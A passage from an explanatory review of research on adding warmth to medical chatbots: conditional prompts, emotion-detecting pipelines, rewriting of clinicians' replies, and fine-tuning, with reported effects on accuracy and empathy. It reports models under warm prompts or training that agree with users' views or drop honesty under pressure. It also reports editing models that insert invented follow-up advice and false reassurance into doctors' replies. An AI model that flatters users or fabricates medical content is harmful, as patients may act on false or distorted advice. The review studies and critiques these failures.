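Warmth could still help indirectly if it led patients to say more. *Health Inquiry with AI* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people in mainland China, who discussed imaginary health problems with a chatbot that did or didn't express empathy in words. When it did, people's messages were five or six Chinese characters longer on average, but people weren't significantly more likely to ask questions, voice worries, state their own views or volunteer background information. Zheng and colleagues suspect that some of the extra text was politeness. The topic made far more difference than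 the empathy did. For instance, people asked more questions about an embarrassing symptom and expressed more worry about mental health.

### Is there evidence that patients benefit?

Trials show that some health chatbots help people. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled 18 studies of adolescents and young adults and found that chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.37 standard deviations more than control conditions did (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.58). But these studies didn't compare warm chatbots with plain ones, so the benefit could come from the exercises, the information or simply having something to talk to.

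*Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a randomised trial of messages about bowel cancer screening. About 960 people were split between a chatbot, a single AI-written message, expert-written material and a control group. Participants found both kinds of AI text more empathetic than the experts' material. The trial can't isolate the effect of tone, because the texts differed in many other ways. It also measured whether people intended to be screened, not whether they went.

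The fitness study by Li and colleagues comes closest to isolating tone. They built three versions of a WhatsApp coach on GPT-4o. They prompted one not to be empathetic and another to be empathetic. The third added software that detected openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, and suggested replies modelled on those of health professionals. Participants switched versions each week for six weeks.

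| | No empathy | Empathy prompt | Prompt plus software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily steps | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but intention and confidence rose faster with the third version than with the first, by about 0.011 points a day, or half a point over six weeks. The *p*-values were 0.031 and 0.047, which is weak evidence when a study tests several outcomes. The plain empathy prompt showed no reliable effect of this kind.

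The analysis included only 13 of the 33 people who started the study, and they could hardly tell the versions apart. The study could easily have missed a small benefit or a small harm. The participants were also healthy young adults who wanted to walk more, a very different situation from deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance.

A proper trial would give patients the same chatbot with or without one sentence asking for warmth, then record what they understood and what they did. It would need far more people. Suppose 60% of patients seek the care they were advised to seek, and the sentence raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

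(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353 patients.

What a trial measures matters as much as its results. Lower anxiety is good for a patient with a harmless rash, but a patient with chest pain who feels calmer may stay at home instead of seeking care. If the trial measured only how patients felt, both would count as successes.

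## Do conditional instructions, rewriting or training work better?

Rewriting a clinician's answer is probably the safest way to add warmth, if the editing model is good and is strictly instructed not to add content. But it requires an answer that a clinician has already written. Conditional prompts, which ask for warmth only in some situations, take almost no effort to add. They avoided the accuracy losses of strong warm prompts but added little warmth. Training has given mixed results.

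### Prompts that ask for warmth only where it fits

Besides their blanket prompts, Shi and colleagues tested three conditional ones on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B:

- The selective prompt asks for clear, concise answers to factual questions and adds "Do not add unnecessary warmth." On emotionally sensitive topics, the model should acknowledge the person's feelings in one or two sentences and then help.
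- The accuracy-first prompt ranks accuracy above tone. Warmth must never lead the model to hedge a correct answer, agree with a wrong claim or soften a refusal.
- The guardrailed prompt also adapts the tone to the situation, and it forbids the model to agree with incorrect claims in order to be supportive.

Suppose someone writes that they are worn out from looking after their mother and asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her warfarin. Under any of these prompts, a good reply would acknowledge the exhaustion in one sentence and then say plainly that the combination can cause dangerous bleeding.

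The table compares the three prompts with the minimal prompt, which forbids emotional language, on empathy (CounselBench score from 1 to 5) and accuracy (percentage correct on MedQA).

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, empathy | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | Llama, empathy | Llama, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.67 | 75.6 | 3.47 | 55.0 |
| Selective | 3.35 | 76.2 | 3.64 | 61.8 |
| Accuracy-first | 3.79 | 76.6 | 3.78 | 58.6 |
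| Guardrailed | 3.79 | 76.6 | 3.77 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o-mini answered at most five more of the 500 MedQA questions correctly, which could easily be chance. Llama answered 34 more correctly with the selective prompt, and that difference would be statistically significant even if its answers under the two prompts were unrelated. The supportive-friend prompt had sharply lowered Llama's score.

Conditional prompts raised empathy only a little. The light blanket prompt raised it slightly more than they did on GPT-4o-mini and about as much on Llama, so an operator who only wants a little warmth doesn't need conditions. The advantage of the conditional prompts over the light one was that Llama answered more accurately with them.

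On GPT-4o-mini, the selective prompt made replies less empathetic than a prompt that bans emotional language, even though every test question was about mental health, where the selective prompt is meant to produce empathy. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the line about unnecessary warmth, which they think the model applied too broadly. The two-sentence limit could also be the cause, but the guardrailed prompt has the same limit and scored 3.79, so their explanation is more likely. Nobody seems to have tested the selective prompt without the line about warmth.

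On questions of opinion, the accuracy-first prompt worked best against sycophancy for both models, but GPT-4o-mini still chose the answer matching the user's view 89% of the time and Llama 77%. This may be an unfair test of the prompt, because its rule about correcting wrong beliefs hardly applies to opinions.

Another test, MASK, is closer to the situation of a patient insisting on a false cure. It checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, for instance when a user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. With the accuracy-first prompt, the share of honest responses rose from 12% to 66% on GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 85% on Llama. The extreme warmth prompt also raised GPT-4o-mini's share, to 51%, so the accuracy rule may not explain all of that model's improvement. On Llama, every blanket request for warmth lowered honesty.

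### Systems that detect the patient's emotion first

With a conditional prompt, the model decides whether a patient needs sympathy and writes the answer in the same step. Some developers make that decision a separate step.

The simplest version uses a word list. *Dual-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot for Women’s Health (HerCare)* (Zaman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that counts the emotion words in each message and picks one of three goals. For example, fear, sadness or anger leads to "validate and reassure", while signs of trust or anticipation lead to "empower and inform". The software adds the goal to GPT-4's prompt, along with five passages from a Mayo Clinic website and five from Reddit. GPT-4 must state which kind of source each piece of information came from.

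The 243 women who completed the study gave HerCare a median rating of 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, but another 92 consented and didn't finish. Zaman and colleagues didn't test a version without the emotion step for comparison or clinically review the answers. Word lists tend to treat illness words as signs of distress, so a calm question about cancer screening might well trigger unnecessary reassurance.

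*EmoMed* (Nasonov, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as the detector. It reads the message and returns one word, such as "anxious" or "frustrated", and the answering model adapts its tone to that word. The comparison version has the same prompt without the emotion instructions, which is a much better control than most studies in this area have. Nasonov and colleagues report that the emotion-aware version was more empathetic "without compromising clinical accuracy". The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged factually accurate, with arrows running from the comparison version to the emotion-aware one.

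| Answering model | Text questions | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32 → 46 | 5 → 10 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 39 → 39 | 20 → 20 |
| Qwen3 VL | 24 → 24 | 30 → 25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20 → 20 | 5 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56 → 48 | 30 → 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 32 → 56 | 5 → 20 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 28 → 37 | 20 → 15 |

On average accuracy didn't fall, but an operator uses one model, not the average of seven. Gemini did worse on both sets.

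The tests may be too small for these changes to mean much in either direction. The paper doesn't give the size of its test sets, but the unrounded text scores for Gemini and Claude are all exact multiples of 1/25, and most of the other scores fit 46 questions. If Gemini and Claude were each tested on 25 text questions, Gemini's fall is two answers and Claude's rise is six. The 95% confidence interval for 14 correct answers out of 25 runs from 37% to 73%, so a test this small could miss a serious loss of accuracy.

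The empathy score rose for all seven models on the image questions, even though these come from pathology textbooks and similar collections, not from worried patients. Grok's score went from 0.37 to 0.87 on a scale up to 1. A system that adapted to the user's emotions should have left the tone of these answers mostly unchanged.

In a blinded comparison, 34 of 44 people preferred the emotion-aware answers, though the paper elsewhere gives the number of participants as 48. They also noticed no loss of accuracy, but few people without medical training could have spotted one.

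*RECAP* (Srinivasan, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025) is the most elaborate of the three systems. It takes the model through five steps before the patient sees anything. In one example, a patient is sick from chemotherapy, scared that it won't get better, and unsure what to tell their sons. The model first summarises the situation. It then picks three psychological factors and rates them, here low control, moderate support and high uncertainty. Next it lists likely emotions and scores each from 1 to 5, giving fear a 5, guilt a 4 and hope a 2. Finally it writes a reply that addresses the strongest feelings first. A clinician can read and correct the intermediate steps, which isn't possible when a model produces only a warm answer.

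Two oncology fellows rated replies to 25 invented patients without knowing which method had produced them. RECAP's replies averaged 3.41 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the same model with no special instruction. Replies written under a blanket instruction to be "an empathetic, supportive clinician" averaged 2.94, so that instruction did not improve the fellows' ratings. In three-turn conversations, RECAP's lead over the uninstructed model nearly disappeared (3.77 to 3.71), and it won only five of the ten conversations.

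Srinivasan and colleagues also used HealthBench, which scores health conversations against criteria written by physicians. With their largest model, RECAP raised the overall score from 0.46 to 0.54 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.17 to 0.14. Accuracy fell slightly at all three model sizes. The researchers call the loss a "deployment choice" and suggest a separate fact check for settings that need precision. The one-line supportive-clinician instruction scored 0.52 overall with the same accuracy, so it achieved most of RECAP's gain on this benchmark. RECAP also requires several times as much computation per answer, and the researchers used only open models partly because of the cost.

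### Rewriting what a clinician wrote

Rewriting a doctor's reply is easier for a model than writing its own. If the reply already contains the right advice, the model only has to change the tone.

In the experiment by Barone and colleagues, semantic fidelity was highest when the models rephrased a doctor's reply. The rewritten answers averaged between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on the model and dataset, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.85 for answers the models wrote themselves. The researchers treat this as evidence that rewriting is the best strategy, but a model that is given the doctor's reply is almost guaranteed a high score. Copying the reply word for word would score exactly 1 and improve nothing. The measure is also too imprecise to rank the methods. On patients' questions, GPT-5 scored 0.85 without seeing the doctor's reply, slightly more than Claude scored for rewriting it.

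Patients' ratings are better evidence. Rewriting the official MedQuAD answers raised trust from 2.5 to between 4.5 and 4.7 out of 5, and rewriting doctors' replies to patients raised it from 4.60 to between 4.75 and 4.95. "Caring" was the emotion classifier's top label for 76.5% of Mixtral's and Med-PaLM 2's rewritten MedQuAD answers, compared with 53% and 41% under the "Empathy Prompt". However, the rephrasing prompt asks for a supportive tone and the "Empathy Prompt" doesn't, so that instruction may explain the difference just as well as the doctor's text does.

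Rewriting made the official answers only a little easier to read. The originals scored at grade 11.5, and the versions by Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-5 scored between 10.3 and 11.2. Barone and colleagues report a much larger improvement of 6.6 grades for GPT-5 because they compare its rewrites with its own formal answers instead of with the official answers it rewrote.

The two experts gave Mixtral's MedQuAD rewrites full marks for accuracy and the other models' rewrites 4.0 or 4.5. *From Generation to Collaboration* (Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better check. The team, some of whom had earlier built the EMRank metric, used 163 messages that patients sent after prostate cancer surgery and the doctors' replies, which averaged only 66 words. They estimated that 91% of the questions needed information from the patient's own records, so a chatbot without those records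 could not have answered them properly.

Their fact check uses a language model to split the doctor's reply and the edited reply into separate medical facts. It then asks whether each text supports the other's facts:

fact recall = the doctor's facts that the edit still supports ÷ all the doctor's facts

fact precision = facts in the edit that the doctor's reply supports ÷ all facts in the edit

Suppose a doctor writes, "The scan shows a small kidney stone. Drink two litres of water a day." The edit reads, "I know this has been frightening. The scan shows a small kidney stone, which should pass by itself. Drink two litres of water a day, and call us if you get a fever." The edit keeps both of the doctor's facts, so recall is 1. Only two of its four facts came from the doctor, so precision is 0.5. Both additions lower precision equally, although the advice about fever is good and the claim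 that the stone should pass may be wrong.

With a simple request to make the reply more empathetic while keeping its meaning, all four editing models lost facts and added others.

| Editing model | Doctor's facts lost | Share of the edit's facts that were added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.3% | 24.8% |

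Gemini also did the fact-checking, so the results may be biased towards its own phrasing. The check also flagged somewhat too many facts. Two researchers reviewed the facts flagged in Llama's edits and confirmed 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions, which would lower Llama's figures to about 15% lost and 18% added.

Two urologists read Llama's 163 edits without seeing the automatic results and found possible fabrications or inaccuracies in 32 of them. The most common problem, in 13 edits, was a recommendation for follow-up that the doctor hadn't made. Eleven edits contained assumptions or errors, four gave unnecessary advice, and two gave false reassurance.

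Short replies were the riskiest to edit. The models seemed to pad them, and Mistral's precision was 0.65 for short replies and 0.88 for long ones. Asking for more empathy also lowered precision. When Luo and colleagues changed "empathic" to "high empathic" in the prompt, Gemini's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80, and "extreme empathic" lowered it to 0.78. Recall barely changed, so the more empathic versions added invented content without dropping more of what the doctor had said.

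The urologists' findings led to a constrained prompt. It forbids false reassurance, alarming language, and any new medical facts, advice, warnings or follow-up steps, and it requires roughly the original length. With Gemini as the editor, recall was 0.99 and precision 0.93, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 for the simple prompt.

The evidence for that improvement is limited because it comes from only the 14 questions that didn't need the patient's records. At the study's average of about six facts per reply, the rise in recall is roughly three facts in total. Luo and colleagues report no fact check of the constrained prompt with the three weaker models, where it was most needed.

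They also compared the edits with answers Gemini wrote from the question alone, which had a recall of 0.39. This comparison has the same weakness as the similarity scores, since a model that wasn't given the doctor's reply can't be expected to repeat it. They acknowledge that such answers may be medically sound.

Edits made under the constraints were still warmer than the doctors' originals. Two LLM judges preferred the constrained edits to the originals in at least 90% of cases, whichever model made them. The judges disagreed about whether the constrained edits were worse than the simple ones. For Gemini's edits, one judge preferred the simple version in 65% of pairs and the constrained version in 28%. The other called most pairs a tie and otherwise leaned towards the constrained version. No patients rated the constrained edits.

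The main drawback of rewriting is that a clinician has to write the reply and should read the edited version before it goes out. This approach therefore suits a clinic's inbox but can't help someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at five in the morning. An unsupervised chatbot could imitate it by writing a plain answer, rewording it, and using the fact check to compare the two versions. That would catch facts that changed during the rewording, but not mistakes in the plain answer.

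### Training a model to vary its tone

Fine-tuning models to be warm in all their answers raised their error rates in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on the kinds of task the model would later face and matching the tone to each. They collected 4,803 examples and had GPT-4o write the answers. In the adaptive version, the answers were direct for maths, logic and legal questions, firm when users made mistakes, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for mental health questions. In the uniform version, GPT-4o used the supportive-friend prompt for every answer.

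The table gives percentages for the first three tests and a score from 1 to 5 for empathy.

| Model and training | MedQA | Medical-o1 | Honesty (MASK) | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59 | 43 | 50 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uniform | 59 | 47 | 27 | 3.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive | 55 | 46 | 42 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 66 | 49 | 31 | 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, uniform | 68 | 43 | 22 | 3.56 |
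| Qwen3-8B, adaptive | 64 | 45 | 51 | 3.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), original | 68 | 47 | 68 | 3.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), uniform | 66 | 46 | 55 | 3.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), adaptive | 64 | 48 | 62 | 3.58 |

Adaptive tone scored two to four points lower than uniform warmth on MedQA in all three models. Each gap is 20 questions or fewer out of 500 and could be chance, but the consistent direction is somewhat at odds with the idea that medical answers need a professional tone to stay accurate. On Medical-o1, adaptive tone did slightly better in two of the three models.

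The honesty scores are the clearest evidence for adaptive training. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Adaptive training lowered it by less in Llama and DeepSeek-R1, and raised Qwen3's score by 20 points.

These models lost less accuracy than those trained on general ChatGPT conversations, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the match between training and test. They may be right, but the matched dataset was also less than a third of the size, and less training usually causes less forgetting. They didn't train a version on the same tasks with no added tone, although they had rightly noted that the work of Ibrahim and colleagues lacked this control.

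The training raised Llama's empathy score by at most 0.14, half as much as the light prompt did, and lowered Qwen3's. It also didn't reliably improve the medical answers, even with medical questions in the training data.

Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A judge model scored each answer from Qwen2.5-7B on whether it understood the user's feelings, expressed care well and met the user's unspoken need. The main reward was the harmonic mean of the three scores, 3 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which falls sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5, so being effusive can't make up for misreading the patient.

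The empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Scores on MedQA and Medical-o1 hardly changed, while trivia and honesty scores each fell by about six points. The reward included the judge's rating of an answer's accuracy but no check against a known correct answer, so a confident mistake could still have earned a high score. These results come from one run on one small model.

Fine-tuning at this scale needs only modest computing power, since each run used a single graphics processor. The greater burden comes when operators move to a new model, because they have to repeat the training before they can start testing, whereas they could test their old prompt the same afternoon.
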